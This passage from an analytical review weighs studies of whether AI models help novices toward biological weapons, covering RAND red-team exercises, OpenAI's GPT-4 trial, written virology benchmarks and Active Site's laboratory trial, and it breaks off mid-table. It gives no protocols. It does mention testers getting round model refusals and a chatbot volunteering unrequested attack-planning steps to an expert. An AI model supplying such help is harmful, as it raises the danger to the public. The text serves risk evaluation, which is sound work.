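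Iraq's failure is hard to blame on a lack of skill alone. According to Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers, its programme began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime then replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Iraq therefore lost at least some relevant skill that it already had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could answer that management matters largely because it determines whether people learn from each other, so the two causes can't be fully separated. That seems right for a state programme, but a lone attacker has no leader who might purge competent staff and no colleagues to learn from.

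Hymans's more serious objection is that the book never defines success. It counts South Africa's programme as a failure, yet the programme developed weapons for assassinations, which was mainly what its leaders had asked for. In 1979 a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk accidentally released a biological agent. Hymans writes that the release might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, although the book dates large-scale testing of the corresponding weapon to the late 1980s. A programme can evidently fail by an army's standards and still gravely endanger civilians. Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything when it was so badly run. He suggests that its scientists may have escaped interference from Moscow because it was so large and fragmented.

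A handful of cases can also support only limited statistical conclusions. Egert says the three smaller programmes never really came close to success. Suppose that each had a 63% chance of succeeding. All three would still fail about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Three failures therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that such programmes succeed more often than not. The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the three as comparable and independent attempts, and because Hymans disputes one of the failures.

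The five programmes are also not a random sample. Egert would have liked the book to include the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who ran a much more primitive programme in Oregon. An anonymous commenter on Olvera's essay calls that group's 1984 attack relatively successful and attributes Aum Shinrikyo's failure to freakish incompetence. The comment is weak evidence about Aum, but studying only ambitious programmes will probably lead people to overestimate how much skill a crude attack needs. All five programmes also predate chatbots. They are better evidence of how projects go wrong than of how often a present-day attacker would fail.

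### Skills that take days and skills that take years

Jia and colleagues think the word "tacit" makes the barrier look higher than it is, because people use it for everything from handling a pipette, the tool that biologists use to measure and move small amounts of liquid, to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They arrange laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them:

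| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Handling small volumes of liquid, keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a workflow | Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Optimising a procedure | Adjusting it to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
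| Diagnosing new failures | Working out problems that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgment, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier for novices, who would often need years of practice and a mentor to acquire it. But they argue that such judgment may be unnecessary, because beginners can learn basic skills fairly easily and the simplest misuse requires nothing more.

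The evidence for the first premise is good. American institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer biological systems. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues add that training materials are widely available and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. The trend predates chatbots. In 2014, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had partly eroded tacit knowledge in the life sciences, but they also warned that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge get a distorted picture of the threat.

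Those numbers don't bear on the second premise, because a critic could accept all of them and still think that misuse requires the skills in the lower rows. The three years of adaptation at Stepnogorsk belong in the row for optimising a procedure, and the people doing that work had expert help. But Stepnogorsk was a production site for a superpower's army, so its difficulties may be weak evidence about a smaller project with lower standards.

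The number of trained people favours neither side of the argument. If well over 100,000 people a year graduate in biology in one country, a shortage of basic skill can't be the only reason that biological attacks are so rare. Most people may lack the harder skills or the materials. Or very few biologists may want to hurt anyone, in which case the rarity of attacks is little evidence of how difficult they are.

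Both sides think a mistake here would be dangerous. SecureBio worries that people will be falsely reassured, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worries that careless claims about how easy the weapons are to make will encourage people to try. She quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce.

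### Learning at the bench

Olvera argues from biologists' daily work that biology is closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences, because people learn it by watching someone else and then failing many times under supervision. A protocol may specify gentle handling, but people learn how gentle to be only through practice. Experienced staff also know the quirks of their own equipment, such as an incubator that runs slightly warm. Someone working alone in an improvised laboratory often wouldn't know what they were missing, and might take weeks to understand why an experiment had failed, if they ever did.

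Her leading example, pipetting, is weaker than it looks. She writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right, but 50 attempts could easily fit into the few days that Jia and colleagues allow for learning manual techniques under supervision, so the two accounts hardly disagree on this point. Her better examples concern judgment, such as noticing that something has gone wrong before an instrument shows it. These skills belong further down SecureBio's table, where Jia and colleagues also expect slow progress.

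The reader who commented on her essay, and who claims experience working with DNA, thinks she also exaggerates the manual difficulty. The reader says that handling most solutions takes only ordinary hand-eye coordination and knowing how to use a pipette, and that introductory chemistry courses already cover the measurement errors she describes. That is one person's opinion, but it points to a real gap in her case, because the difficulty of handling unusually fragile materials doesn't show how hard laboratory work usually is.

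### RAND's report on tacit knowledge

SecureBio accepts that some tacit knowledge is a barrier. Brent and McKelvey go further in a December 2025 RAND report, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They want analysts to stop presuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They consider safety assessments that rely on this presumption flawed, and fear that such assessments create a false sense of security.

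Brent and McKelvey's first piece of evidence is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* recounts that he had no real scientific training and learned difficult chemistry from material on the internet. His notes show that he did more than follow instructions, since he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey judge his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations researchers use with animal viruses.

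Breivik's case refutes the claim that nobody can learn demanding technical work without a mentor. But he appears in the report because he succeeded, so his case doesn't show how many other people could do the same. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, whereas a stray microbe in a culture multiplies.

Brent and McKelvey then talked with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology procedure, and conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. They argue more broadly that tacit knowledge breaks down into separate capabilities, and that a model may be able to put many of these into words. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly claims that language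 models can help users substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

No novice carried out the procedure, so the conversations are evidence of knowledge-based uplift at most. Brent and McKelvey could also check the answers, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues beginners cannot do because they lack the background to recognise a serious error. Models gave wrong advice in Active Site's trial, which supports her argument to some extent but also weakens the idea that missing hand skills explain the whole result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) that those models also handled badly written questions poorly, and that newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

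Part of this dispute is about definitions. The RAND report counts as tacit only what people can't easily articulate, so know-how stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. By this definition, a model can never supply tacit knowledge, but it can reduce the amount of know-how that is tacit by articulating it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this approach reduces tacit knowledge to a list of tips, when some of it is unconscious and passes between people only when they work side by side for a long time. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins's account blurs the distinction between knowledge and the things that knowledge can be about. For example, a physicist can describe exactly how a bicycle stays upright, but a person who has read the description may still be unable to ride one.

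However, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may overstate her case. She writes that even error-free instructions do not give people laboratory skills. That is true of reading alone, but a patient beginner can read, try, see what happens and ask again. This is slow, especially when a failure has several possible causes, but Breivik learned in roughly this way.

### From the teaching laboratory to unsupervised work

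SecureBio's numbers come mostly from people who learned in schools and universities, so it matters whether they are as competent outside them. A University of Colorado Boulder course (2024), open to students of any subject, teaches laboratory basics and then more advanced techniques in modules. Students also look after the space, schedule equipment and restock materials, as members of a research group would. The course gives some support to the view that beginners can learn a good deal quickly.

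But the course exists because students found it hard to join research groups without previous experience, which suggests that professors don't assume ordinary classes have prepared them. Its organisers see it as a way into research laboratories, where students would work with experienced colleagues. Even during the course, students have instructors and written guidance for each module. Somebody working alone and in secret would have none of this help except what a chatbot could provide.

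Manual skills probably carry over fairly well from one laboratory to another. Problems are more likely when conditions in the new laboratory are different and there is no experienced person to ask. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that laboratories differ in their water, equipment and supplies, so people who move a procedure have to modify it. Adapting a procedure in this way is the kind of skill that SecureBio's table lists as taking months to years to acquire.

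Whether a model crosses a threshold about novices therefore depends on which rows of that table an attacker would need. If the upper three are enough, a model that coaches a motivated beginner through a few months of practice could cross the threshold, even if it is useless when something unprecedented goes wrong. If an attacker also needs the lower two, the same model may fall well short, and a developer who tests only whether it knows the documented fixes would conclude too early that it had crossed the threshold. The developer would learn more from testing whether a beginner with the model can adapt a harmless procedure to an unfamiliar laboratory.

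## Does AI supply missing information? Planning exercises and screen-based tests

Most research on AI and biological weapons is done outside the laboratory, so it bears mainly on whether people lack information. Two early studies with control groups, published in January 2024, found little or no benefit from using AI. Two years later, novices with AI were outscoring experts on some tests, and much of the debate had shifted to what those tests measure.

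### RAND's red teams

For the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three plan fictional biological attacks. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. RAND calls the two models LLM A and LLM B. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

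Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 on whether the biology would work and whether the operation would. RAND combined the two scores into a "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root, which lowers the score of a plan that is strong on only one side. One team scored 4.50 for its operation but 1.25 for its biology, so its viability was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

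Plans written with a model had an average viability score of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the range RAND labels satisfactory. But the study had only 12 plans, so it could have missed a real benefit. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better.

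A team's membership seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and got the lowest score of the four teams without AI. If that scenario is excluded, the apparent penalty for using AI grows from 0.22 points to almost 0.6.

RAND also added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all of which had access to a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third team was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But only four experts scored that plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it below the best ordinary team's plan, which scored 5.11. Chat logs and interviews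 suggested that the team's biology score came from careful reading of academic papers rather than from the model.

The logs also help explain the null result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B was more forthcoming, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The result therefore reflects the models' safeguards and unreliability as well as their knowledge, and it would be a poor guide to the effect of a more knowledgeable model that refused less.

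The RAND study reassured people at the time. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shared it partly because the writer had passed on earlier claims about the danger and thought the negative result deserved as much attention. The post also warned about the effect of team composition.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial from the same month. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five written tasks that together covered the stages of creating a biological threat, and typically finished in about three hours. Graders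 scored each answer out of 10 without knowing whether a model had helped with it.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI tested each task, group and measure separately. With that many comparisons, a few are likely to look significant by luck, so researchers normally require stronger evidence for each one. None of OpenAI's comparisons met that stricter standard. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else, so the null result depends partly on how many comparisons it made.

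The gain among experts is close to the top of the range consistent with RAND's data. The studies use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but they don't really contradict each other, even though one found a small drop and the other a small rise.

The difference between 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students may come from the model, the people or both. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

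OpenAI also inferred that expertise or laboratory access is more likely to be the bottleneck than information, because its participants found detailed methods and troubleshooting advice online more easily than it had expected, yet bioterrorism is rare. (Mouton and colleagues count 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years.) This inference leaves out motive, which could also explain the rarity. And the participants were biologists and biology students, who know what to search for and can tell a useful paper from a useless one, so their experience is weak evidence of how much information someone without that background could find.

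OpenAI tried treating a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. The company admitted that it was unclear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and thought this would probably change as the technology for turning information into physical threats became easier to get. This was an early acknowledgement by a developer that a threshold for information depends on the other two bottlenecks.

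The two studies narrowed the dispute for a while, because neither found the large effect that some people had feared. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both research teams might have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but the teams in its study had only written plans.

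### The Virology Capabilities Test

Results from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 written test of laboratory troubleshooting, revived the worry. According to Hindustan Times, three dozen leading experts, who each answered only some of the 322 questions, averaged 22%. The latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists.

The strict marking helps explain why leading experts average only 22%. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones, with no partial credit. Suppose that every question has five statements and that a person's judgments of them are independent. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will then get about 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), and someone who judges 90% correctly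 will get about 59% right, which is roughly the latest models' score.

On individual judgments, the models may lead the experts by about 90% to 74%, although the published scores make them look almost three times as good. That is still a big lead over specialists. It also counts against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge, because a model trained only on descriptions of experiments could beat virologists at troubleshooting only if at least some of that skill can be put into words.

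A sceptic can accept the scores and still doubt that they matter much outside the test, because the test's questions supply details that a novice with a failed experiment would first have to notice. The test therefore widened the dispute. The scores helped persuade AI companies to add safeguards, but they led others to ask what a written test can show about an attacker.

### Novices with several models

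*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported in February 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, an American firm, describes a trial that tested people directly. The ten participants without scientific training answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between questions with AI and questions without it. The 47 with technical training typically did one long computing task each, with or without AI. Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers, whereas RAND's teams had only one model. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

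The main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes that interval as one for an odds ratio, which differs slightly from a ratio of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% success rate means odds of 0.25. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift of about 3.5 times, or about 12 percentage points. The effect is large by either measure, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

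On the Virology Capabilities Test, the control group scored 5.1% and the novices with AI scored 27.7%. The control group might have done about as well by guessing, because someone who tosses a coin for each of four statements gets all four right about 6% of the time. On a similar test about work with human pathogens, scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%.

Novices with AI also beat the experts' average on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they could spend up to an hour and a half on each virology question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Extra time can't explain the uplift, since the control group had just as long and still scored 5.1%.

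AI didn't improve scores on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design exercise. People with AI scored 53.4% and the control group scored 58.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, AI helped on the other tasks mainly by finding and selecting information. The evidence is thin, because only about 15 people did the exercise, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. But this is one of the few results in this literature that bears directly on whether information is the bottleneck.

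The trial made it much harder to argue that AI tells novices nothing they couldn't have found online. It did less to settle whether information was what they lacked. The researchers suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but everyone in the study worked on a screen, and the researchers call whether this carries over to physical laboratories an urgent open question.

### Why the AI often did better alone

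Adding a person to the AI often made the score worse:

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard general questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

The most likely explanation is that the novices didn't trust the models enough. Most of them (83.1%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half (51.9%) expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking an answer helps only if the checker can tell whether it is right. Suppose a model is right half the time and its user, working alone, is right 5% of the time. If the user replaces a random half of the model's answers with their own, they will be right 27.5% of the time.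 In the study, novices who deferred more to the models did tend to score higher.

Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because the researchers could see afterwards which model had done best on a test, whereas a novice had to choose between several models without that information. Humanity's Last Exam, where people with AI did better than AI alone, is weak evidence that human judgment adds something, because some participants found its questions posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

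People with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, against about 35% for the control group. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners can't recognise serious errors. This argument is usually reassuring, because it implies that they will follow bad advice. In this trial, however, participants with AI lost more marks by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Which mistake lowers performance more depends on how often the model is right, and in Active Site's laboratory trial, the models were often wrong.

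Users therefore limit uplift, but possibly only temporarily, since novices might learn to defer more or models might get better at explaining which answers to trust. If a developer measures only what novices achieve with a model today, it could underestimate what they will achieve with the same model in a year. Testing the model alone could overestimate what people can do with it now. When a threshold refers to help for people with a basic technical background, it isn't obvious which score should count.

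### Which questions still tell models apart

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a question that every new model gets right can't show whether the newest is more capable than the last. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues, used item response theory to find out which biology tasks are still informative.

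Item response theory comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *b*, and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)). Suppose two models' abilities are one unit apart. On a task whose difficulty equals the weaker model's ability, the weaker model succeeds 50% of the time and the stronger one 73%. On a task four units easier, they succeed 98% and 99% of the time, so a tester would need many more attempts to tell them apart.

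Ellison and colleagues conclude that many biology tasks are no longer informative, but that some difficult ones still separate the best models from the rest. Recent improvements are concentrated in those difficult tasks, so it is hard to dismiss rising scores as better performance on easy questions. However, the difficult tasks are only theorised to be relevant to real-world risk, so the study narrowed the dispute about whether models are improving but did not resolve what the improvement means.

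Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, is more pessimistic about benchmarks in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. It finds that all publicly described benchmarks have saturated rapidly, even those that concentrate on practical laboratory skills. It adds that benchmarks leave out so many real-world complications that nobody can be certain what this saturation implies for biological risk. For most other evaluations, developers publish so little about their methods that outsiders can't tell what the tests measure.

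People distrust benchmarks for opposite reasons. Many sceptics of AI risk think high scores exaggerate the danger because the tests leave out the physical work, while Brent and McKelvey worry that inadequate benchmarks give false reassurance. Both could be right about different tests. Before one model's release, SecureBio found that it had record scores on written tests but blind spots on topics that could be misused. SecureBio still concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated was a critical concern. The scores alone would not have revealed the blind spots, which on their own might have made the model seem too safe.

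### What expert testers can testify to

Some of the most alarming evidence comes from experts whom companies hire to test their models. In April 2026 David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the American government on biological threats, described one such test to the New York Times. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a syndicated copy of the article, a chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. SFist, a San Francisco news site that summarised the article, reports that the chatbot also gave him steps he had not requested. Relman said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient.

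Relman's testimony should carry some weight. It shows that a model produced dangerous-looking advice despite whatever safeguards it had at the time, and that a highly qualified reader found the advice disturbing. A trial that reports only average scores might miss an unprompted suggestion of this kind. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also told the newspaper that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning in their answers, and other researchers confirmed this.

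But without a control group, nobody can say how much the model added. Relman might have found the same material through a search engine or learned it from a colleague. His experience also doesn't show how often the model would give such answers, or whether a novice could get them. An expert's questions are likely to be better than a novice's, and an expert can fill gaps in the answers without noticing. Nobody tried to carry out the advice, so its apparent quality rests on the judgment of the people who read it.

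Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such output reflects publicly available information and does not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged that risks remained and said they were strengthening their safeguards. The claim that the information is publicly available has some support. Mouton and colleagues found in 2024 that the troubling answers in their study generally mirrored information already online, and participants in OpenAI's study had found a good deal online without AI.

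But information can be public without being much use to a novice. In the *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* trial, the control group had hours to search the same public internet as everyone else and got about one answer in twenty right. People with AI did more than three times as well. A search engine returns pages that match a query, so it is of limited help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Relman said the chatbot had filled this gap for him. AI could still provide a large uplift in information even if the companies' first claim is entirely true.

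The companies' second claim, that the output doesn't enable real-world harm, is about what people can do with the information. Experts quoted in the same coverage agreed that an attack would still take significant expertise. Anthropic's own planning trials support this so far, since biologists with AI wrote better plans but every plan contained critical errors. Relman described what a model would tell him, and the companies replied that this information isn't enough to cause harm. Because they were mostly answering different questions, the exchange widened the dispute more than it narrowed it.

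## Does AI help at the laboratory bench?

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest trial so far. Beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the whole job than beginners without it, though AI may have helped them with parts of it. People disagree about why it didn't help more, and an analysis from November 2026 has reopened the question.

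### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos study came out first, in December 2025. Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly assigned ten laboratory employees to use either the internet alone or the internet plus ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. Each person then tried a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, in which each day's work depended on the previous day's.

Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five people with AI got through but only one of the four people left in the control group did. Luck could easily explain this. If AI had no effect and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would land in the AI group about 26% of the time.

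Participants who failed could try again, and by the end four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five people in the control group succeeded, but the successes it describes in the separate attempts add up to two. Neither group's result shows what people could do alone, because an expert helped when somebody got stuck, for example by helping to word a question to the model.

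The researchers' observations of people using the models are probably more useful than the success rates. They suggest that a model can contain a lot of biological knowledge and still be awkward to use as an assistant. Early runs used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch video. It often told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button, and most people found it distracting and went back to text. The later model didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

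Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where each person gets stuck. Active Site had already taken the opposite approach in its trial, with many more people and one main outcome that it fixed in advance.

### How Active Site ran its trial

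Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, which ruled out trained biologists but not people who had studied some biology. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were fairly close to the people with basic technical backgrounds whom Anthropic describes in CB-1.

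They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours in all. There were five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, as a warm-up;
- keeping human cells alive and growing, which biologists call cell culture;
- assembling pieces of DNA, which they call molecular cloning;
- producing a harmless virus;
- measuring an amount of RNA.

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together roughly model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person succeeded at all three.

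Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a procedure, work out how the equipment operated and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked but couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. Active Site wanted to simulate somebody learning alone.

The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, after its release in August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations, so refusals are less likely to explain this result than the one in RAND's 2024 study. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in.

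Active Site took more precautions than Los Alamos had. It registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. It also used firewalls to block the control group's access to AI. Four of the group's 76 members admitted to occasional use anyway, but leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions.

After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, which affected the main outcome. They had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. They made the change before they could see which group had done better, so it is unlikely to have favoured either one.

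### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift, which is the ratio of these two rates, is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. But the groups differed by only one success, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The separate tasks look a little better for AI. Active Site reports these success rates, with the differences calculated before rounding:

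| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | +4 points |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | +14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −3 points |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6 points |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +4 points |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1 point |

The largest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

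This result is suggestive, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers tested four tasks as secondary outcomes but, unlike OpenAI in its trial of GPT-4, didn't require stronger evidence for each one. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 19% of the time. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which measure evidence that AI helped but not that it hindered. Two-sided tests would roughly double the P-values.

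Finishing a task is a crude measure when so few people finish, so the researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, and the only exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 16 out of 17, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.)

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 22 steps aren't independent. Anybody who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. People with AI started tasks more often, and that alone would tend to keep the AI group ahead on every later step, even if AI gave no further help. A better analysis counts each person once, by the furthest step they reached. In that analysis, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

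A head start could still matter, because someone who gets through the early reading and orders materials in the first week has more time to repeat failed experiments. The trial lasted only eight weeks, so some participants who were making progress may have run out of time.

### The pooled estimate

The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model to get one overall figure. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were probably similar but not identical, and that some people are generally better at laboratory work than others. The estimate for each task therefore also draws on results from the other tasks. The estimate for a task that hardly anyone completed moves further towards the average than the estimate for a task with many successes.

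By this method, people with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the 1.42 estimate is the most informative single number in the paper.

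The interval's upper limit of 2.62 should reassure anyone who feared that chatbots already made novices ten times as likely to succeed, but it applies to one task, and a weapon would take many. If somebody had to complete three independent tasks and AI made success at each 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.9 times as likely (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). That doesn't seem to have happened in the trial. The same model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, presumably because AI helped so little with cloning.

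### What low completion did to the trial

The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier. They predicted that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that other people were also too optimistic.

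Because only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, the trial lost much of its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed the effect if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished. By a standard calculation, detecting that change with 90% power would take more than 400 people in each group.

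However, the trial is more informative when uplift is measured as a difference rather than a ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, far below the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. A developer could therefore say that AI probably produced at most about seven extra successes for every 100 novices. The ratio is much less certain, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so a developer who measures uplift that way could fairly call the result inconclusive.

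Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, thinks the base rate is a valuable result in itself. In an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, he writes that people used to disagree a lot about what novices could do without AI. If a later trial finds an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, it will now be easier to work out what that means for biosecurity.

The few successes also tended to come from the same people. In the control group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Five of the 76 people succeeded at both, when only one or two would be expected if the two outcomes were unrelated. Some of this overlap arose because people who dropped out failed at everything, but part of it is probably that some novices are good at laboratory work. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture.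 An average over all participants may therefore be a poor guide to the most able novices.

Nine people across both groups completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. Righetti told Hindustan Times that the success of any novices at all should not be dismissed. He has a point, but the nine did not make a virus from scratch, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. The researchers also provided the laboratory and everything in it, simplified the cloning, and chose a virus that is easier to make than some that cause disease.

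### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices using models from the same period had clearly outperformed the control group on screen-based tasks. An obvious difference is that Active Site's trial required people to work with their hands. Many readers concluded that hands-on skill was the bottleneck and that a chatbot can't teach it.

The participants' opinions give this reading some support. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as we would expect if people learn manual work best by watching it. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the models and not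 just with the work.

But the results for the separate tasks fit this reading badly. If missing hand skills were the main problem, cell culture should have been one of the hardest tasks. People have to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the control group managed it without a mentor or AI.

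The paper describes this success rate as much higher than anticipated, which is a little puzzling, because the researchers' own planning figures were almost exactly right:

| Task | Internet only, planned | Internet only, actual | With AI, planned | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
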